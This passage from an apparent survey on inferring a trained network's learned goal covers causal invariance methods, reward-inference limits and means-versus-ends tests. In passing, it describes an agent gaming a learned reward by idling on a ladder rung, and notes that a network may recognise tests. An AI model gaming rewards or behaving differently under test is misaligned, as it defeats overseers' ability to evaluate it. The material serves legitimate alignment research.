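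An empty answer can also mean that every set failed its test, so the tester should check whether any set passed. If the empty set passed, the environments were too similar in the ways that matter. If every set failed, one of the tester's assumptions is wrong. A relevant feature may be missing from the list, or the network may have responded to the same features differently in different environments, perhaps because it couldn't recognise them in one of them.

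### Learning stable features from raw data

Invariant causal prediction starts with a list of variables, but a network that plays a game from the screen receives pixels, and a single pixel doesn't represent an object such as a coin. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to learn the features as well. Its example is a network that distinguishes cows from camels. In photographs from one country 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in photographs from another 90% do. A classifier that relies on the grass should therefore give it a different weight in each country, whereas one that relies on the animal's shape can use the same weights in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the image for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

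This is hard to compute, so in practice they minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + μ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average error in environment e, Φ is the network's prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The second term is a penalty with weight μ. It is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its training method, IRM, on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so that the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. They coloured the images so that colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance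 on the test. One trained with IRM relied less on colour and did better.

IRM depends on the colour's reliability varying between the training environments. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go right" were equally reliable in all the training levels, so IRM could not have favoured the first rule over the second, however the levels were divided into environments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many training environments IRM needs when some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that changes between environments. If everything is linear, there must be more training environments than changeable features. Otherwise, some classifier that uses the changeable features will satisfy IRM's condition and make fewer errors in training than the classifier that ignores them, so IRM will produce that classifier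 instead.

This is because changes in different features can cancel. Suppose two equally noisy background features predict the label with strengths 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments, so IRM can treat the sum as a stable feature. A third environment with strengths 2 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable too, because its strength falls to 3. Invariant causal prediction would have rejected the pair after two environments, since the best weight for each feature differs between environments. But it can do this only if someone has already listed the two features separately.

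For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier can ignore the changeable features on almost all the training data and incur almost no IRM penalty, yet rely on those features in any environment different enough from the training ones. If the features' relation to the label is reversed there, the classifier can be wrong more than 97% of the time. With many changeable features, telling this classifier from a truly stable one would take an enormous number of samples. The proof shows that IRM's objective permits such a classifier, but not that training a real network would produce it.

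The practical version of IRM can do worse than ordinary training even where true IRM does better. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the digit problem to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. Shape agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agreed with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The average test error was 0.18 for the true IRM solution, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version with a very large penalty. That penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and a predictor that mixes shape and colour can pass this check in every environment. Adding any number of training environments would have led to the same solution if colour was right more than 72% of the time in each. When actual networks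 were trained on coloured digits, however, the practical version did about as well as ordinary training.

### Recent results on the number of environments

When the analyst can measure the variables directly, a small number of environments can be enough to identify what causes what, even in non-linear systems. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) proves that two extra environments can identify the whole network of causes and effects, if the causal rules stay the same and only the distributions of the random inputs change. Earlier results for general non-linear mixtures usually required the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of random inputs. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) extends the result to any system without feedback loops whose random inputs can be worked out from the measured variables. A network's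 choice between left and right may not meet this last condition, because many different inputs can lead to the same choice.

Finding the stable features may still take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the one stable feature from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. They also calculate how the amount of data needed depends on the environments when the shifts come from the label. It is proportional to

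k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number of stable ones, E is the number of environments and γ measures how much the environments differ. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, but doubling how much they differ cuts it to a quarter. A tester with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a few very different levels than from many similar ones.

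### Training on the right causes

Researchers mostly use these methods to train better models. de Haan and colleagues apply the idea to imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. It will predict the recorded driver's actions almost perfectly but fail on the road, where the light comes on only after the network has braked. They call this causal confusion, or causal misidentification. Its symptom is that the imitator performs worse when given more information.

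They cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert's recorded actions better than a network that couldn't. But when the two networks drove, the one that could see the path covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. In their own experiments, they added the expert's previous action to the observations in five simple control tasks and video games. The imitators' predictions remained excellent, but their scores fell, and some failed completely.

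Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of the features, which gives a candidate policy for each subset, and then to identify the right one. One way is to let the candidates act and compare their scores. This found the true causes within tens of attempts on two control tasks. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most. This worked on the same two tasks but not on the video games.

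Both methods work best when each input corresponds to a single feature. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one task so that every number mixed several features, the score after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also criticizes them for testing the remedy only in simplified environments where they had inserted the misleading feature themselves. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither an expert to question nor a score. It varies the state in which each demonstration starts and uses the results to hide misleading observations from the imitator. Under the paper's assumptions, it never hides an observation that influences the expert.

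*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) extends the invariance principle to imitation policies, and *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) extends it to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

None of this reveals what goal an existing network has learned. Suppose the developers of a CoinRun agent move the coin in a tenth of the training levels and run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the outcome. They may find that the coin causes the reward, which they already know because they wrote the reward function. They would not find out whether the network has learned to run right, which would still earn the reward in most levels. Training with IRM would not settle the question either. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) points out that IRM and similar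 methods aim at robust prediction and are not guaranteed to find direct causes.

### Treating the network's choice as the outcome

To learn about the network's goal, the tester has to find out which features cause the network's own choices. De Haan and colleagues ask the same kind of question about the expert. They note that setting the brake light on or off and watching the driver would show at once that the light doesn't affect braking. The tester runs this kind of test on the trained network instead of the driver.

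This is an easier problem than the one Peters and colleagues addressed. They designed their method mainly for cases where careful experiments are impossible, such as when the data come from changes nobody controlled. Someone testing a network in a simulator can usually place each feature at random. No hidden variable can then influence both the features and the network's choice, because only the tester's random numbers determine the features. The tester also can't mistake an effect of the choice for a cause, because the features are in place before the network moves. The network's weights are fixed, so its rule for turning observations into actions is the same in every level.

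Suppose the tester builds 100 levels, randomly and independently placing the coin and the lamp on the left or right in each. The network goes right in 45 of the 50 levels with the coin on the right and in 5 of the 50 with the coin on the left, a difference of 80 percentage points. For the lamp, the figures are 26 and 24 out of 50, a difference of 4 points. With this many levels, chance alone typically produces differences of about 10 points. The coin clearly affects the network's choice, while the lamp has at most an effect too weak to detect with 100 levels. Halving the uncertainty would take 400 levels.

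Randomising both features also shows whether the network responds to them only in combination. A network might go to the coin only when the lamp hangs above it. If the tester moved just the coin, the network would ignore it, and the tester might conclude that coins had never affected its behaviour. Levels with all four arrangements would show that it responds to the coin and lamp together.

It is hard to change one feature and nothing else. A coin that moves to the left may also be nearer to the start, closer to an enemy or easier to reach, and any of these might attract the network. The tester can vary the distance and the enemies independently too, but only after thinking of them. If a feature that nobody listed always moves with the coin, it creates the same problem as the lamp in the first example, and the 80-point difference is no evidence of whether the network follows the coin or that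 feature.

The result also holds only for the range of levels tested. Kamath and colleagues study when a relation that is stable in some environments is also stable in the rest of a family, such as all the levels that differ in one adjustable setting. If the probabilities vary very regularly with the setting (as an analytic function, which a power series describes around each point), almost any two settings are enough in a problem with finitely many inputs and outcomes. If they vary only continuously, even testing every setting in the first quarter of the range may not be enough, because the pattern can change beyond it. Nobody has shown that a neural network's choices are regular enough for two settings to suffice, so spreading the tests over the whole range of interest is safer.

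Even a clean result identifies a cause of the network's choice, and that cause may not be its goal. Suppose the network goes wherever the lamp is, whether or not there is a coin below it. Its goal may be to reach lamps. Or its goal may be to reach coins, and it learned in training that a lamp shows where to find one. It may also need the lamp's light to reach something else. Placing the lamp at random can't distinguish these explanations, because the network goes to the lamp under all of them.

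## Telling goals apart from beliefs and abilities

A network's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, as the lamp example shows. Most identification theorems, including those of Amin and Singh, avoid this difficulty by assuming a re-optimising agent, which knows the new dynamics and acts optimally after every change.

Testers usually work with a frozen model, which is a trained network with fixed weights. The model may fail to detect a change in the environment, predict its consequences incorrectly, or lack the skill to respond.

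### One action, several explanations

One test in the two-state environment swaps the effects of "stay" and "go" in A. A re-optimising agent then presses "stay" in A if it has Reward 1, for staying in B, and "go" if it has Reward 2, for pressing "go" in A. A frozen network might not detect the swap, so there are four cases, two for each reward depending on whether the network detects it.

| Goal | What the network expects "go" to do | What it presses in A |
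|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | Leave it in A (right) | "stay" |
| Reward 1 | Take it to B (wrong) | "go" |
| Reward 2 | Leave it in A (right) | "go" |
| Reward 2 | Take it to B (wrong) | "go" |

A network might press "go" because it has Reward 2, or because it has Reward 1 and an outdated belief. A tester who assumes the agent re-optimises will conclude that it has Reward 2 in both cases. Pressing "stay" would be much better evidence, because it fits only one row.

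The same problem arises with people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. The second explanation seems absurd only because of what we already know about students.

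### Behaviour fixes neither the planner nor the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any false beliefs and biases. The agent's policy is

π = p(R)

and an observer who knows π perfectly still has to split it into p and R. They prove that any reward fits any policy under some planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π will do.

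A network that runs right may also have an equally odd pairing of planner and reward, in which the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and every action the network takes has a reward of 1. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible pair also leaves the behavior unchanged. For example, a network that seeks coins competently acts exactly like one that wants to avoid coins and is as bad at it as possible.

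Such pairs can't be rejected for being contrived, because they are about as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. A pair yields the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and the odd pairs add only a few lines to the policy. This holds even if "plan the shortest route to the coin" is a very short program, because the odd pairs can use that same program to generate the policy. The mirror image needs only two extra minus signs.

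They also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the odd ones. For a human, the reasonable pair would have to specify how strongly each bias acts, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. This part of the argument is weaker for a small game-playing network, but even if the pairs are equally simple, we can't use simplicity to identify the intended one.

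Testing in more environments doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a planner can follow any rule in any environment. The mirror image makes the same predictions everywhere, so a tester who only wants to predict behaviour can use either explanation. The choice matters to someone who wants to know what the network would do if it were more capable, or who gives the inferred reward to another system to maximise. An observer also has to settle on a planner before there is a definite answer to which reward function best predicts the model's choices.

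### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which they can't derive from behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards can be inferred with a few such assumptions. They simulated agents on random 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others had a bias, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping. A neural network then learned both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers judged each inferred reward by how much true reward an agent would collect if it planned to maximize the inferred one.

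Assuming only that an agent plans the same way on every grid led to about 3% of the maximum. Also starting the learner from a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent raised this to 86%. Giving the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations instead led to 90%. Assuming that every agent was optimal led to 67%, and assuming that every agent was a softmax agent led to 80%.

The failed version illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. On new grids with the walls moved, its planner and reward together predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% to 64% for the two successful versions. So good predictions, even in changed environments, don't guarantee that the inferred reward is right.

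Developers of a trained network can defend such assumptions more easily than someone watching a stranger can. They know the training reward and levels, and training favoured whatever earned a high score, so it is unlikely to have produced a network that plans skilfully and then does the opposite of what it wants. But developers can't use this knowledge to tell whether the network learned "go to the coin" or "go right", since both earned full reward in training.

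### Small errors in the assumed planner

An observer whose model of the agent's planner is almost right may still infer the wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The size of the resulting error depends on which part of the assumption is wrong.

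Errors in the assumed choice rule can be fairly harmless. Skalse proves that an observer who wrongly assumes a softmax agent will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies in that environment, provided the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often, as an epsilon-greedy agent does. But if the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the only safe mistake is a wrong value of the softmax parameter λ, which only rescales the reward. If the observer assumes a perfectly greedy agent, no mistake about the choice rule is safe.

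Errors in the discount factor are worse. Suppose the observer assumes 0.5 when the true value is 0.51, and sees a greedy agent with Reward 1 settle in B. Reward 1 shaped with a potential of 0 at A and 200 at B also seems to fit this behavior. At a discount factor of 0.5, the shaping doesn't change what the agent does. At 0.51, it acts like an extra penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every step that ends in B, which outweighs the reward of 1 for staying there. An agent with this shaped reward would therefore leave B and remain in A, the opposite of what the observer saw.

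Skalse measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by nearly 0.5 or more. The same holds for errors in the dynamics. These are worst cases and can require extreme rewards. If the observer knew that no potential exceeded 10, the penalty in the example could be at most 0.1, too small to make the agent leave B.

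For a frozen network, the error in the dynamics may be large. If the network still acts on the dynamics it trained with, an observer who analyses its behaviour using the new dynamics is wrong by the full size of the change.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing an agent's goal doesn't make the agent predictable either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI whose objective the observer knows and whose beliefs about the effects of its decisions exactly match what happens in its training environment. Such an AI is called grounded in the paper. It knows about the intervention and picks the decision it expects to work best.

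In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half do well with treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to that blood pressure.

The training data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment at the new level. The AI must have some belief about this, but any belief fits its behaviour so far. It may expect treatment 1 to work for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The preference gap is the AI's expected success with one treatment minus its expected success with the other. The gap could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both lower bounds are negative, so the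 observer can't rule out either treatment as the AI's choice.

The observer can rule out a decision d\* exactly when some other decision d is better even in the worst case. If the AI has no further information about the patient, the condition is

P_d(z, success) > P_d\*(z, success) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

where z is the value that the intervention fixes, here the blood pressure, and the probabilities come from training. The left side is the least success the AI could expect from d, and the right side is the most it could expect from d\*. With the success rates in the example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had already had that blood pressure. When the condition fails for every alternative d, two sets of beliefs fit all the data, and the AI would reject d\* under one but not under the other.

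Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer knows less or the change takes another form.

| Situation | Lower bound, 1 over 0 | Lower bound, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs, known objective, known intervention | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the training probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
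| New population where 90% have that blood pressure, with data on it | −0.55 | −1 |
| AI knows that something changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that the data provide no information. The observer also gets −1 on both gaps if the AI pursues a proxy and the observer doesn't know how it relates to the measured outcome. People trying to find out which goal a network has learned are usually in this position. Training in several environments helps, because beliefs can differ less when they must match more data.

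### What competence shows about beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the world model from the policy and the goal. A tester who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the world model.

An earlier theorem shows how an agent's competence constrains its beliefs. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large set of interventions, those decisions almost always determine an approximately correct causal model of the variables that matter for its objective. The model's error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of optimal. They recover the model by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding the point at which the agent's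 decision switches. If the medical AI had chosen well under enough such mixtures, the observer would know what it believes about the missing 60% of patients.

The theorem applies to an idealised agent that knows which intervention has taken place, and to decisions that don't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover games. Richens and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act over many steps and pursue whatever goal someone sets them. Suppose such an agent handles every goal of up to n successive parts, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

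√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, and its choice indicates which one is more achievable. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 parts give the probability to within about 0.075. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to agents that choose at random or don't see the whole state.

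Both theorems take the objective as given, so they are awkward to use when a tester wants to discover it. A network that ignores the coin is bad at collecting coins but very good at going right. The tester can infer the network's beliefs from its competence only after deciding which of these it was trying to do.

An agent's policy reveals even less where the agent does badly. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent falls well short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. The agent may therefore be planning badly with a correct model or planning well with a wrong one. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that watching the agent for longer may not settle which. It describes a family of environments that would look the same over any number of episodes, although the whole shortfall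 comes from the decision procedure in some and from the model in others. The only difference between the environments may be what would happen if the agent took actions it never tries.

### Four ways to introduce a change

The swap test gives different results depending on whether the tester makes the same change without notice, announces it, gives the network time to adapt, or retrains the network afterwards.

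| Design | Network with Reward 1 presses | Network with Reward 2 presses | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | "go" | "go" | Whether anything it observes reveals the swap |
| Announced | "stay" | "go" | Whether it understands the announcement |
| Time to adapt | "go" at first, then "stay" | "go" | Memory, and skill at learning from outcomes |
| Retraining with Reward 1 | "stay" | "stay" | The reward used in retraining |

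If a change is hidden and the network isn't told about it, the test measures only the network's habit. The result predicts well what the network will do when its surroundings change unnoticed, but it can't distinguish between the two goals. The network can see a moved coin, so moving the coin measures recognition and goal together.

Announcing a change is meant to rule out ignorance as an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed, and the announcement supplies that knowledge. It has to describe exactly what changed, since Bellot and colleagues show that a vague warning can make an agent less predictable. A language model can be given a written description of the swap, but a game-playing network needs a signal whose meaning it learned in training, such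 as a red light that was always on when the controls were swapped.

Given time to adapt, a network with fixed weights can use its memory of earlier attempts. If a network whose goal is to be in B presses "go" and finds itself still in A, it has a reason to try "stay". *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an ideal planner for this situation, which keeps probabilities for both its environment and its current state and updates them as it goes. Early attempts may be exploration, so later ones are better evidence of the goal. A network without memory can't adapt, because it sees the same state each time. The tester should also keep the training reward out of what the network observes, or the network may learn to follow that signal during the test.

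Testing a network both with and without an announcement of the change is more informative than using either design alone. If the network presses "go" without notice and "stay" after an announcement, it made the first choice because it didn't know about the change. If it presses "go" both times, the tester still doesn't know whether it has Reward 2 as its goal or failed to understand the announcement.

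The theorems need an agent that re-optimises for its own goal in the new environment. Retraining can make a network act well there, but it optimises for the reward the tester uses. If that is Reward 1, the network learns to press "stay" even if its old goal was only to press "go". Likewise, a CoinRun network retrained on levels with the coin on the left may start collecting coins because retraining taught it to, whatever its old goal was. How quickly it learns might be a clue to that goal, but the new behaviour may simply have been easy to learn. If a system stores its reward model separately from its model of the dynamics, retraining only the dynamics model could preserve the old goal.

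### Checking ability separately

A control level checks whether the network can do what the test requires, in a situation where the candidate goals call for the same behavior. Suppose a CoinRun network runs right when the coin is on the left. It may be trying to reach the right-hand end of the level, or it may never have learned to run left. The tester can build a level with the coin at the right-hand end, as in training, but with a route that first leads left around a wall. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end both require running left there, so a network that completes the level has shown that it can run left.

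It is harder to check whether the network recognises a coin in an unfamiliar place. If the agent follows instructions, the tester can ask it to fetch the coin from there. If the agent succeeds when asked but otherwise ignores the coin, neither a failure to recognise the coin nor a lack of skill explains why the agent ignored it.

Without such controls, extra test levels soon stop helping. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coin-seeking network can't recognise coins on the left, and so runs right as a right-seeking network would. However many levels the tester runs, the results can't shift the odds towards "go right" by more than a factor of 1/0.5 = 2. The earlier figure of 81 to 1 after two levels holds only if each error is independent of the last. If control levels reduce the chance of a recognition failure to 5%, the limit rises to a factor of 20.

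A control has to match the test closely, because an agent's ability varies from place to place. Lu and colleagues built agents that planned routes through a maze of 625 squares using incomplete knowledge of where each move led. They first checked which moves an agent chose in line with the true probabilities. When they put a key and a door at places that passed, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. It wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at places that had failed. The agent was planning for the goal the researchers had set in both tasks, so its wandering did not mean that it lacked that goal.

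A network that passes a control may still not use the same ability in the test, especially if it can recognise tests. A failed control is easier to interpret. If the CoinRun network can't get around the wall even when both goals lie beyond it, its failure to turn left for a coin is weak evidence about whether its goal is the coin.

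## Telling ends from means

Suppose an agent picks up a key, opens a door with it and then receives a supervisor's approval. It may value keys, open doors or approval. If every key opens its door and every open door brings approval, the agent will go for the key whichever of the three it values.

A means looks like an end because a planning agent values a state for everything it expects to happen afterwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to be healthy. In the second case, a healthier ice cream would be better for her than more vegetables.

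A common way of learning rewards from people's choices can provably confuse means and ends completely. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within two short sequences of events. If people also consider what each sequence will lead to, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes, then the method learns from comparisons of single steps a "reward" equal to each state's long-run value plus a constant.

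An agent that maximises such a reward may never reach the end. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the route to a key includes a ladder. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a learned reward, that stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep receiving reward for being there.

### Three interventions

The key example forms a simple causal diagram, in which each arrow means "affects":

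agent's choice → key → open door → approval

We assume that fetching the key takes the agent a little effort, so it leaves a key it has no use for, and that it understands every change the tester makes.

The tester can **supply the outcome** by opening the door before the agent starts. An agent that values keys will still fetch the key, but one that wanted it only to open the door will leave it. The tester has to supply the end rather than the means, because an agent that is handed a key would not fetch another under any of the three goals, if one key is enough.

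The tester can break the link between means and end by changing the lock so that the key no longer fits. An agent that values keys still takes the key, while one that wanted to open the door leaves it. This test works even if the tester cannot supply the end.

A tester can shorten the episode so that it ends before the key becomes useful. Suppose the agent needs 3 steps to reach the key and 8 to open the door, and approval arrives at step 12. If the episode ends at step 5, only an agent that values keys themselves has a reason to fetch one. The tester doesn't need to know what the key is for, only that its benefits come after the episode ends.

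| Setting | Values keys | Values open doors | Values approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Takes key | Takes key | Takes key |
| Agent already has a key | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Door already open, approval follows | Takes key | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Approval guaranteed, door locked | Takes key | Takes key | Leaves it |
| Key doesn't fit the lock | Takes key | Leaves it | Leaves it |
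| Open door brings no approval | Takes key | Takes key | Leaves it |
| Episode ends at step 5 | Takes key | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Episode ends at step 10 | Takes key | Takes key | Leaves it |

Two settings are enough to separate the three goals: a key that doesn't fit, and a door that brings no approval. An agent that takes the key in both values keys, one that takes it only in the second values open doors, and one that leaves it in both values approval. If the agent takes the useless key but leaves the working one, none of the three goals explains its behaviour. (Tests of whether language models seek reward ask about the last link in a chain like this.)

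### Intention by guaranteed outcome

Ward and colleagues formalise the idea of supplying the outcome. An agent with policy π intends an outcome Y if, once Y is guaranteed, some alternative policy π̂ would be at least as good:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

Suppose an open door gives the agent a utility of 1 and fetching the key reduces its utility by 0.2, so fetching the key is worth 0.8 and leaving it is worth 0. If the door is sure to be open, leaving the key is worth 1, more than the 0.8 from fetching it, so the agent intended to open the door. If the agent is sure to have the key, not fetching it is also worth 1, because the key opens the door, so the agent intended to get the key too. If approval is guaranteed but the door stays locked, leaving the key is still worth 0, so approval was a side effect.

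The definition deliberately counts means as intended, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. But in a simple chain like the one from key to door to approval, the whole set of intended outcomes reveals the end, because the end is the last outcome the agent intends. An agent that values keys intends only the key, one that values open doors intends the key and the door, and one that values approval intends all three.

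An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 6 overall. If one benefit is guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 4, so she still donates. If two are guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 8, so she stops. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make her stop if they were guaranteed. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which belongs to none of them.

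Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of the definition depends only on whether the policy changes when the outcome is guaranteed. They concede that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible. Announcing the guarantee can also change more than the tester intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence named the explosive, so it may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

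### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. 75% of the time it ends up on the side it chose, and 90% of the time the cheese is on the right, so choosing right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice instead sent the mouse to the wrong side 75% of the time, choosing left would be better, and a mouse that knew this would switch.

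To find out whether the mouse values its position as an end, the tester changes the environment so that where the mouse stands no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means.

Kenton and colleagues define a variable's mechanism as the rule that produces it from its causes. An agent values a variable for its own sake if the agent still responds to changes in that mechanism after the tester has removed all the variable's effects on other things. The response must also disappear when the agent's action no longer affects anything.

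In the key example, this means changing the lock, then testing the agent with the key on the left of the room and again with it on the right. An agent that values keys goes to the key wherever it is. One that values open doors or approval ignores the key in both places. One that has only learned to walk left does so both times, but a single test with the key on the left would have suggested that it valued keys.

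Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, including which variables are decisions and which are ends. The proof assumes that agents re-optimise and break ties in a fixed order, and that the tester can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The tester can cut only the links in the diagram, so if the diagram leaves out approval, an agent that seeks approval will appear to value open doors for their own sake.

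A trained network with fixed weights generally doesn't count as an agent under this definition, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent instead. They compare the network to a thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. This is little help for testing a frozen model, because retraining would not show which goal the existing network learned. If the network can adapt without retraining, either by using its memory or by being told of the change, the test can apply to it directly.

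*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that have no model of their environment. It starts from Duff's legal definition, under which someone acts with an intention if they want an outcome, believe the action might bring it about and act because of that belief. An agent's training might stand in for the belief, since it made successful actions more likely, but the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

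### Why a good prediction favours the means

MacDermott and colleagues criticise *Discovering Agents* for not defining which variables are mechanisms. Two diagrams of the same mouse, one with mechanism variables and one without, lead to different answers about whether the mouse is an agent. Their own measure, which scores a candidate utility by how well it predicts behaviour, avoids this problem and gives a degree instead of a yes or no, but it does not separate ends from means well.

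They prove that if an agent's decision can affect a target T only through a set of variables S, and nothing else connects the two, then

goal-directedness towards T ≤ goal-directedness towards S

Suppose a key opens a door 90% of the time, the door never opens without it, and an open door is worth 10. A utility function that assigns 9 to having the key and 0 to not having it then predicts the same choices as the utility function for open doors, so the key scores at least as high as the door. MacDermott and colleagues see a benefit in this, because evidence that an agent is pursuing something next week must already appear in what it pursues tomorrow. But it also means that a high score for tomorrow's outcome can't show whether the agent's goal lies further ahead.

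Changing the locks so that the key fits in only half the rooms breaks the condition. Suppose the agent can see where the key fits and takes it only there. A utility function that values only keys must make the same prediction in every room, so it does no better than a coin flip and scores 0. One that values open doors predicts the agent's choice perfectly where the key fits. Where the key doesn't fit, the door stays shut whatever the agent does, so this function predicts a coin flip. Its average score is 0.35, which rises to 0.69 if it also includes a penalty for fetching a key. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under interventions, but leave this to future work.

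Without interventions, the best-scoring utility can be narrower than the true goal. Lengthening the goal area in a small grid from one square to four cut the true goal's score from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for a utility fitted to the behaviour stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

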